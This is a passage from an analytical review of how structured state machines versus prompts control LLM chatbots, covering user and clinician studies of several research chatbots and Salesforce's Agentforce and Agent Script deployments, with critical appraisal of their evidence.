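The part that code controlled varied little from child to child, while the number of follow-ups, which depended on the model's check, varied by as much as its average. Some of this variation is desirable, because a child who gives vague answers should get more follow-ups than one who gives full ones. The check's agreement with the researchers is a better guide to predictability, because the researchers' judgment reasonably approximates what a developer would expect. The check and the researchers agreed on 78 of 91 answers, or 86%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a conversation with ten open answers would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing no errors, by the p^k calculation.

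The evidence that generated text helped is also weak. The nine successful follow-ups amount to one per child, and some may have worked only because they asked for more detail. For example, a template could produce "Can you tell me what specifically you were coding today?" with little more than the word "coding" from a language model.

The design also limited how much the children could benefit, because the model could write only when an answer was inadequate. The answer from the child with the bead crown had passed the check, so the chatbot moved to its prepared question about what had caused the change and never asked about the new design. Sharma and colleagues recognise this as a missed opportunity and recommend following up on strong answers too. This would make conversations more responsive but also longer, and several children already thought there were too many questions.

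As with the goal-setting chatbots, testing a version with fixed re-prompts would show whether the model's wording adds anything, and including a group with no re-prompts would show whether asking again helps. A freely prompted model might have discussed the bead crown at length or never asked about the child's plans.

The researchers kept the chatbot out of the robot-building sessions because they could not fully guarantee the model's output, and they supervised every conversation.

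## Interviews and transcripts: what users and clinicians notice

The robot-camp study gave enough detail to trace a complaint about repetition to the re-prompts. Most interview studies, however, usually test only one version of a system, so readers have to infer the cause of a complaint, even though interviews record what people liked and disliked in more detail than a rating can.

Three of the five systems discussed here used a state machine. The other two kept all their steps in a prompt, and users of one of them still called it scripted.

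### A voice agent that asks about your day

The voice agent in *Graphing the Everyday* asks people about their daily routine so that a health app can later suggest a walk at a good time. The study is from August 2026, but the agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to generate its replies. After each turn, software adds the events, places and free periods the user mentioned to a knowledge graph, along with the relations between them, such as a gym visit that comes after dinner. Each state has a goal, which code turns into a new prompt for GPT-4o. Some transition checks read the graph directly, while others use the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make a judgment. The designers intended the conversation to return to earlier states when a user revises something.

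Sixteen people talked to the agent in a laboratory, then gave interviews and examined diagrams of the states and the graph. The researchers divided the participants' comments into 221 remarks and sorted them by theme. One participant could make several remarks on the same theme, so the totals don't measure how many people raised it.

The feedback included 29 remarks that the agent sounded natural, 17 that the conversation was too long, 14 that the agent was narrowly goal-driven, 12 that it went round in loops, and 10 that the exchange was collaborative. One participant called the conversation "quite natural" but wanted it cut to two or three minutes.

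GPT-4o wrote every reply, so the wording was fluent and the follow-up questions made sense. But it wrote each reply to meet a goal set by the state machine. One participant told the agent many times that they did not need its help, "but it insists on giving a time". Another felt that the agent wanted them to make a choice instead of having a conversation.

The agent asked one participant the same question "about 3 times", although they had already given it a fixed schedule. They said it was like talking to a person who did not understand them. The researchers blame such loops on the rigid task structure and recommend abandoning strict state-machine agendas. This is hard to square with a machine designed to go back when users revise their answers, and what participants found in the diagrams suggests at least three separate faults:

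- In 20 remarks, participants pointed out that something they had said was missing from the graph. If a check looks for a dinner time and the graph has none, the code will stay in the same state and ask again.
- One participant traced a misstep to a single wrong transition.
- The participant who heard the question three times looked at the logged instructions and thought they reflected the context better than the agent's replies did. If so, GPT-4o had the information and failed to use it.

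To the user, all three would sound like an agent that wasn't listening. With the diagrams, people without technical training could tell them apart. This is good evidence that this kind of system can be inspected, although the researchers did not check whether the participants' diagnoses were right.

In another ten remarks, people rejected suggested times that were actually free, for example because they expected to be tired by then. The agent collected information about availability but not energy. Another question could fix this, but it would lengthen the conversation, and many remarks were already complaints that it was too long.

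### Two earlier systems with open phases

*ChaCha* (2023) presents a chatbot that encourages children to talk about personal events and their emotions about them. A state machine set the phases of the conversation. GPT-3.5 judged whether each phase had met its goal, and GPT-4 wrote the replies, so the child could talk freely within each phase. The 20 children who tried it, aged 8 to 12, tended to see it as a close friend. Two of them remarked that the questions went only one way. One of those two and a third child noticed that it repeated its questions for each emotion. In long conversations, the model sometimes strayed from the instructions for its phase.

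The repeated questions probably came from the procedure. If the designers wrote one set of questions to use for every emotion, a child who names three emotions will hear the same questions three times. The designers could keep the phase and let the child choose one emotion to discuss, or they could have the questions cover all three together.

A journaling app for psychiatric patients used a similar design in 2024. Its conversations had three main phases: building rapport, exploring the day and wrapping up. A fourth phase handled self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and alerted a psychiatrist. One call to GPT-4 summarised the conversation and recommended whether to change phase. A second call wrote the reply, using the current phase's instructions, the summary and the last six messages.

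Over four weeks, 28 outpatients with depression, aged 12 to 28, wrote 501 journal entries with the app. They liked being able to talk about anything from films to Pilates, and one contrasted this with older systems that responded only to specific words. Several said the app's questions helped when they did not know what to write. Their psychiatrists valued reading about good days, which patients rarely mention in appointments. The psychiatrists also worried that summaries lose a patient's tone and pace, that some patients might exaggerate their distress to influence others, and that rereading old entries could reinforce delusions.

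The published comments do not include complaints about repetition, even though 72% of the journaling app's messages were questions. This may be because its exploration phase did not need any particular answer, so the app could follow whatever the patient brought up. The routine agent had to obtain times and places, which gave it reason to repeat questions. But eight of the 36 people who started the study dropped out through lack of time or interest, and the analysis excluded them. They may have been the most likely to find the app tedious.

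### A stress chatbot with eleven questions

*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, a feasibility study from January 2026, tested a chatbot that helps people reinterpret a stressful event. GPT-4o asked 100 employees of a large US technology company 11 questions in a fixed order. Only the prompt set the order, and no code tracked or enforced it, so this was a whole-procedure prompt and not a hybrid. To limit drift, the model was instructed to draft each reply, check that it fitted the current question, and revise it if it didn't.

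Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. The drop was statistically significant, but the study had no control group, so writing about the problem without any questions might have reduced stress just as much.

Many participants said the structure helped. One compared the session to journaling "but more structured", and said it allowed reflection "without spiraling into anxiety". Another, who often struggles for words, liked having time to find the right ones. A third began the session anxious about presenting to customers in a second language and ended it with a plan to use automatic captions and pause for questions.

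Others disliked the same structure. One said the chatbot "wanted to ask certain questions as opposed to engage in conversation", and another felt they had already answered some of the questions. That user was probably right, because the questions overlap. The second question asks which part of the situation is most troubling, and the fourth asks which thought is most troubling. The seventh asks the user to retype the situation as a trigger, a thought, a feeling and a behaviour, most of which they have given in earlier answers.

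The participants sent an average of 12.8 messages each. If the model asked all 11 questions, it could have asked each person only about two clarifying questions. Much of the repetition therefore probably came from the list the researchers wrote, though they did not check how closely the model followed it.

Some of this repetition has a purpose. At the seventh question, users connect what they have described before they try to reinterpret it. Having the model draft this summary for users to correct would feel less repetitive, but users would do less of the thinking. One participant wrote, "Lots of validation. It might have been better if it had challenged me." The lack of challenge may also have been deliberate. The designers had told the model not to offer advice or reinterpretations, so that users would come up with their own.

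People also disagreed about length. One wanted a longer introduction so that the chatbot could get to know them, while another said their "basic" problem didn't need so many turns. A branch after the first few questions could give people with minor problems a shorter conversation. Only people who finished submitted any answers, so the study excludes those who gave up partway and may understate how many found the questions tiresome.

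### Clinicians judge a chatbot for depression

In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated whole sessions. Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which people plan activities that are likely to improve their mood. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, had to cover seven phases, from an introduction through choosing and planning activities to a closing message.

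Only the prompt enforced these phases. The model wrote a marker to show which phase it was in, and the surrounding script stopped when the model wrote a closing marker, when all seven phase markers had appeared, or after 100 turns. The script did not check whether the model had achieved the goal of one phase before starting the next. This was another whole-procedure prompt, so its results can't show how well a state machine would have done.

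Early versions that gave the model more conversational freedom followed the treatment less closely, so the developers instructed the model to go through the phases in order. They set its temperature to 1, far above the near-zero setting of the goal-setting chatbots, because lower values made the replies too repetitive. A low temperature can therefore make a chatbot repetitive regardless of what controls its phases.

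GPT-4o also played the patients, young people aged 14 to 29 with depression, in 48 sessions. Ten clinicians, two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees, read the transcripts and rated them from 0 to 6. They knew they were judging a chatbot, but learned only afterwards that the patients were artificial.

| What the clinicians rated | Average (0–6) |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to the treatment, 14 components | 4.03 |
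| Overall session quality | 3.94 |
| Assessing mood | 5.42 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 |
| Encouraging users to track activities and mood | 3.02 |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 |
| Safety of messages | 5.90 |
| Clarity of messages | 5.56 |
| Natural flow | 4.25 |
| Rapport | 4.12 |

A score of 3 on the fidelity scale counts as satisfactory for human therapists, but nobody has validated that threshold for chatbots. The ratings also depended somewhat on the rater. When another therapist re-rated 18 of the sessions, agreement on fidelity was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect.

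The chatbot did better on tasks with a clear procedure than on those that needed clinical judgment. For example, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether a nap was suitable. A state machine alone would not have solved this, because code can check that a plan contains an activity, a day and a time, but not whether the activity is good for a depressed person.

A state machine might have helped more in the two sessions with the lowest fidelity ratings. In one, the simulated patient kept asking for general self-help advice. In the other, the patient repeatedly asked, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question as it came, and both sessions turned into loose exchanges of questions and answers.

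Kuhlmeier and colleagues nevertheless report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. They checked this by looking for the stopping conditions, which relied largely on markers the model wrote itself, so this is weak evidence of adherence. Code could have blocked the closing phase until the activity plan was finished. The model would still have needed a good answer to the patient's doubts, because just repeating the request could have gone as badly as it did with the camp child who wrote "leave me alone".

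The clinicians rated the simulated patients 2.75 for authenticity and only 1.23 for difficulty. One clinician said that real patients usually begin by saying they can't think of any activities, whereas the simulated ones readily suggested some. The chatbot's ratings would probably have been lower with real patients. The safety score is also limited evidence of safety, because no simulated patient explicitly mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the crisis instructions were never used.

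### Sorting the complaints by cause

The table groups the main complaints by their most likely cause. Some could belong in more than one row.

| Likely cause | Complaints that fit | Repair that keeps the phases |
|---|---|---|
| A state the user can't leave or revisit | The routine agent kept proposing times after a refusal; a user of the stress chatbot felt the need to explain the situation further | Add transitions for refusals and corrections |
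| A check that ignores earlier answers | The routine agent asked for a schedule three times; the stress chatbot asked for things a user had already written | Search the earlier answers first, then confirm instead of asking again |
| A fixed questioning role | Children noticed one-way questioning; a user of the stress chatbot wanted more of a conversation | Let the model answer questions and contribute something of its own |
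| A weak model | ChaCha strayed from its instructions; the depression chatbot accepted unsuitable plans | Use a stronger model, or give more specific instructions |

The evidence is weakest for states that users can't revisit. The routine agent was supposed to let users revisit states, and the stress chatbot had no coded states. The evidence for a missing exit is better, since one participant in the routine study refused help many times without effect, and the robot-camp chatbot also lacked an exit.

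Checks that don't use earlier answers should be among the easiest faults to fix, since code can store an answer for later, as the clinic's code does with "Thursday". This works only if the record is accurate. The routine agent's graph listed "office" and "workplace" as separate places, and marked one participant as free from 2 to 6 p.m. after they had said they started studying at 2. The researchers suggest that the agent repeat what it has understood and ask whether it is right. A wrong guess would still be irritating, but the user could correct it in a few words.

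Changing the questioning role may have a drawback. The stress chatbot asked questions so that users would find their own answers, and the clinicians wanted the depression chatbot to ask more follow-up questions. But a designer can give the model different roles in different phases. In the journaling app's opening phase, the model also shared bits of information to encourage patients to open up, and it asked more probing questions only later.

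Complaints about weak models are the most likely to be out of date, because all five systems used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A current model would probably follow instructions better and notice more of what users had said, but it would not add an exit to a state that lacks one.

Researchers can't tell from interviews alone which of these causes was at work. Users see only the messages, and a state machine, a long prompt or a low temperature could each make those seem "scripted". In the routine study, researchers also showed participants the agent's state diagram while discussing it with them, which may have encouraged participants to blame the states. None of the five studies compared its system with a version without the structure. Some of the same people might have complained that a freely prompted model wandered or forgot what they wanted.

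Researchers could look for the cause of an unwanted question by replaying the conversation from just before it and changing one thing at a time. To test why the routine agent requested a schedule three times, they could correct the graph, add a transition for users who have already answered, or replace GPT-4o with a stronger model, and generate the next reply several times under each condition. If the repetition stopped only when they corrected the graph, the fault would be in the record, not the state machine. The agent already logs its state, graph and instructions at every turn, so this would require no new participants.

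## Deployed products: what companies report

Some commercial systems hold more conversations in a day than most of the studies with human participants recorded in total, but most of the public information about these systems comes from the companies that sell them. The best-documented case is Agentforce, from the American business-software company Salesforce. Companies use it to build agents, which are chatbots that can also look up an order, change a record or issue a refund. A version that runs these agents on a state machine has been generally available since February 2026.

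### What failed when prompts did the work

In the earlier version, a language model decided at every turn what the user wanted and what to do next. Salesforce describes the results in a guide for software architects. An agent could take different routes through the same workflow on two runs. It kept no record of completed steps, so it sometimes sent users back to repeat one. If a conversation went off course, the agent could lose the information the user had provided and make them start again. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls.

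Mui gives another example in *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, an October 2025 interview about the engineering of the new version. A home builder's agent is helping someone fill in an inquiry form when the person asks about the weather in Austin, and the agent loses track of the form. Mui calls the usual remedy, endlessly rewriting the prompt, "doom-prompting".

Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes similar trouble with an agent that quizzed the company's sales staff about new products. The model wrote questions from company documents and scored the answers. Some days it asked what a product could do for a customer, and other days it focused on a minor technical detail from a 50-page white paper. Salesforce says the quiz worked well after the company added "the right controls", but doesn't specify them.

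A large retailer's agent had trouble with orders that contained several items, each with its own delivery date and status. Pal and Hardebeck report in *How Agentforce Achieved 3–5x Faster Response Times While Solving Enterprise-Scale Architectural Complexity* that small changes in a customer's wording made the model follow different branches of its instructions. Their team switched to interpreting orders with ordinary code.

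Code can record that a form is unfinished and parse a delivery date the same way every time, but it is hard to check in code whether a quiz question would be useful to a salesperson.

### One rule in Agent Script

Developers write the new agents in Agent Script, a language that mixes program logic with instructions for the model. Software turns the script into a graph. A state machine then follows the graph and calls the model only where the script contains instructions for it.

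A typical rule, from Salesforce's *Winning the Agentic Era*, is that a banking agent must verify a customer's identity before it discusses an account balance. Salesforce's *Agent Script* prints a complete script with the same kind of rule for product returns. It works like this:

1. A variable called `customer_verified` starts as false. The order lookup has the condition `available when @variables.customer_verified == True`, so the software leaves it off the list of tools the model receives.
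2. A customer wants to return something. The code sees that the variable is false and adds an instruction to ask for the email address used for the order.
3. The model saves the address, which makes the verification tool available, and then calls that tool. The code supplies the saved address.
4. The tool reports whether it found a customer, and the code stores the answer in `customer_verified`.
5. If the answer is true, the code rebuilds the instructions and the list of tools, which now includes the order lookup. The tool that issues a return stays hidden until the lookup finds that the order is eligible.

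A bank would replace the order lookup with a balance lookup. The model couldn't reveal a balance it had never received, however much a customer insisted, but it could still invent one. Agentforce uses a model to check replies against the retrieved data, so that check can also be wrong.

The rule also guarantees only that verification comes first. Agent Script can't assess how strong the verification is. In the printed example, anyone who knows a customer's email address would pass, though a real bank would presumably ask for more.

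Developers can test such a gate without running the model, by setting the variable to false and confirming that the lookup is missing from the list.

A script can still behave in ways its author did not expect. Salesforce also publishes a "fully scripted" version of the returns agent and states that the model has exactly one available action at each point. In the code, however, after the model has saved an email address, it can either verify the customer or save an address again, and the instructions mention only saving. The architects' guide warns about this kind of fault. If a tool remains available after use and the model is not told to stop, the model may call it indefinitely. The guide also describes a setting that displays a tool's output directly to the user and, as a side effect, skips any code the developer placed after the model's turn.

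### Six levels of control

Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at Salesforce, divide the available methods into six levels. Each level keeps what the previous ones added.

| Level | What the developer adds | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of the agent's tasks and tools | Nearly everything |
| 2 | Written instructions | Whether and how to follow them |
| 3 | Company data | How to use the data |
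| 4 | Variables, which can also hide or reveal tools | Which of the visible tools to use |
| 5 | Whole procedures in code, each available as one tool | When to start a procedure, and with what inputs |
| 6 | Agent Script, with coded branches and compulsory steps | Interpretation and wording, where the script allows it |

Level 4 is enough to hide a balance lookup from an unverified customer, a restriction similar to the condition Lim and colleagues put on their banking tools. A company that needs only a few such guarantees may not need level 6.

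Kharrat and van Leuken warn against too much scripting, even though their guide is for a scripting product. They say a fixed path makes shopping or holiday planning "frustratingly robotic", because people may want to start with the price, the place or the amenities. They also advise against a single script for 500 kinds of IT request, since any policy change could break it. They recommend starting with the lower levels and scripting only those workflows where the logs show that the agent is inconsistent or skips steps. They don't measure how robotic a scripted agent feels or when this drawback starts to outweigh the benefits of scripting.

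Their examples show how much the handling of side questions depends on the script. In one, a technician inspecting an aircraft engine mentions a scratch on the fuselage. The agent records it, then asks again for the missing engine reading. In another, a mortgage applicant asks when a branch opens, and the script can force the conversation into a separate "compliance-reset" phase, although most applicants would probably prefer to be told the opening hours.

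At least one of the promised guarantees looks doubtful. Kharrat and van Leuken show a legal disclaimer in a script line that begins with a vertical bar, and write that the model must output it word for word. But Salesforce explains elsewhere that such lines become guidance in the model's prompt. If so, the model would usually repeat the disclaimer but could still change it. A company legally required to show exact wording should have code send the message.

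### Datasite's before-and-after figures

The most detailed results for Agent Script come from Datasite, which makes software for mergers and acquisitions. Salesforce's *Proving the Power of Script* describes how Grant Roberson, Datasite's only Agentforce administrator, rebuilt its support agent. Deflection is the share of conversations that the agent does not pass to a human.

| Measure | Earlier agent | With Agent Script |
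|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Low 60s (%) | 82% on average |
| Conversations without a clean answer | Roughly 33% | 2 of about 400 |
| Customer satisfaction | Not given | 4.8 out of 5 |

All the figures come from Datasite, and Roberson, who reviewed the 400 conversations, also built the agent. At about 8,000 chats in four weeks, the rise in deflection would mean about 1,400 fewer chats for human staff. The fall in failures from 33% to 0.5% is too large to be chance, but Salesforce does not explain where the 33% came from. Since the agent passes about 18% of chats to a person, the review must have either excluded most handovers or counted them as successes.

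Deflection is the hardest of the three to interpret because customers must now, under the new script, ask the agent a question before it will transfer them to a human. Some will get a good answer they would otherwise have missed and others may give up, and both outcomes would raise deflection.

The satisfaction score matches that of Datasite's human support team, which is good evidence that customers who answered the survey did not dislike the agent. But without a score for the earlier agent, the match can't show an improvement. High satisfaction also doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Valoir's *Accelerating Agentic Time to Value* (2025), an analyst's brief that Salesforce hosts, quotes an unnamed Agentforce customer who reported a satisfaction score of 4.8 and 71% accuracy on hard questions. That was in October 2025, before Agent Script's general release.

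Roberson also removed paragraphs of repetitive instructions during the rebuild. Shorter instructions might have helped on their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the script's effect.

The published speed gains have the same problem. Replies came 75% faster at the retailer with the complicated orders, but Pal and Hardebeck's team had also merged several model calls into one and fetched all the data in a single pass. Salesforce's *How We Rearchitected the Agentforce Runtime to Minimize Latency* reports a 70% reduction in delay across the whole platform from more than 30 changes, including a small specialised model for sorting requests. Salesforce measured this against its earlier system, in which some replies had taken 20 seconds.

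### Had Salesforce lost confidence in language models?

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives' trust in large language models had declined. It quoted Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* summarised the reasons as the models' randomness, their failure to follow some instructions, and their drifting off task when users asked distracting questions. Some commentators took this as a retreat from AI.

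Salesforce rejected that reading. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company wanted more control over agents as customers moved from trials to real work. He said that models reason less consistently as workflows become more complex, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) likewise describes fixed rules as a step forward.

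The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. Executives found that models did not follow long procedures reliably enough, so the company moved the procedures into code and kept using models to interpret requests and write replies. Neither account includes measurements showing that models got worse. Confidence more likely fell because customers were giving the agents harder and riskier work.

Later products also count against a general retreat. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven ready-made agents that Salesforce announced in September. One, Marshall, carries out back-office processes in fixed steps and records every action. Another, Hunter, which was still in a pilot at the time, receives a goal such as saving at-risk sales before the quarter ends, then makes its own plan and pursues it for weeks. Salesforce seems to be adding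 structure where it knows the procedure in advance and giving the model more freedom otherwise.

### Thousands of calls a day, and one rule that was too strict

Balaji and colleagues report that the state-machine design from JourneyBench handles more than 6,000 calls a day for Observe.AI's clients. The software converts speech to text, runs the same step-by-step logic, and converts the reply back to speech. This volume is good evidence that the design is fast and cheap enough for everyday use. Balaji and colleagues call the system reliable but publish no error rate, satisfaction score or comparison with another design for these calls. If 1% of the calls went wrong, about 60 callers a day would be affected.

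No company in these accounts replaced a fixed flow with a freely prompted model. Salesforce came closest when it replaced a single rule. Its support agent had begun to recommend competitors' software, so Salesforce forbade it to mention any other company's products. The agent then became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

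The ban was predictable but made the agent's replies worse, so it is a small example of the trade-off between predictability and response quality. However, it restricted what the agent could mention, not the order of the conversation, and Salesforce gives no figures for the agent before or after the change. Salesforce expects to loosen its scripts as agents prove reliable.

### A test these companies could run

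The accounts of failure are probably the most trustworthy part of this evidence, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, though it has some reason to exaggerate them once it has a replacement to sell. The success stories are weaker evidence, because vendors choose which customers to feature and are unlikely to pick one who found the new version rigid.

Salesforce says it already compares different scripts through experiments on live conversations. It could also assign incoming chats at random to a scripted agent or a carefully prompted one, with the same model, data and rule for reaching a human. At Datasite's volume, four weeks would be enough to detect a difference in deflection of about 2.5 percentage points. Reviewers who didn't know which agent had replied could judge accuracy. Customers could report whether the agent had repeated itself or ignored what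 they wrote, neither of which the published figures cover.
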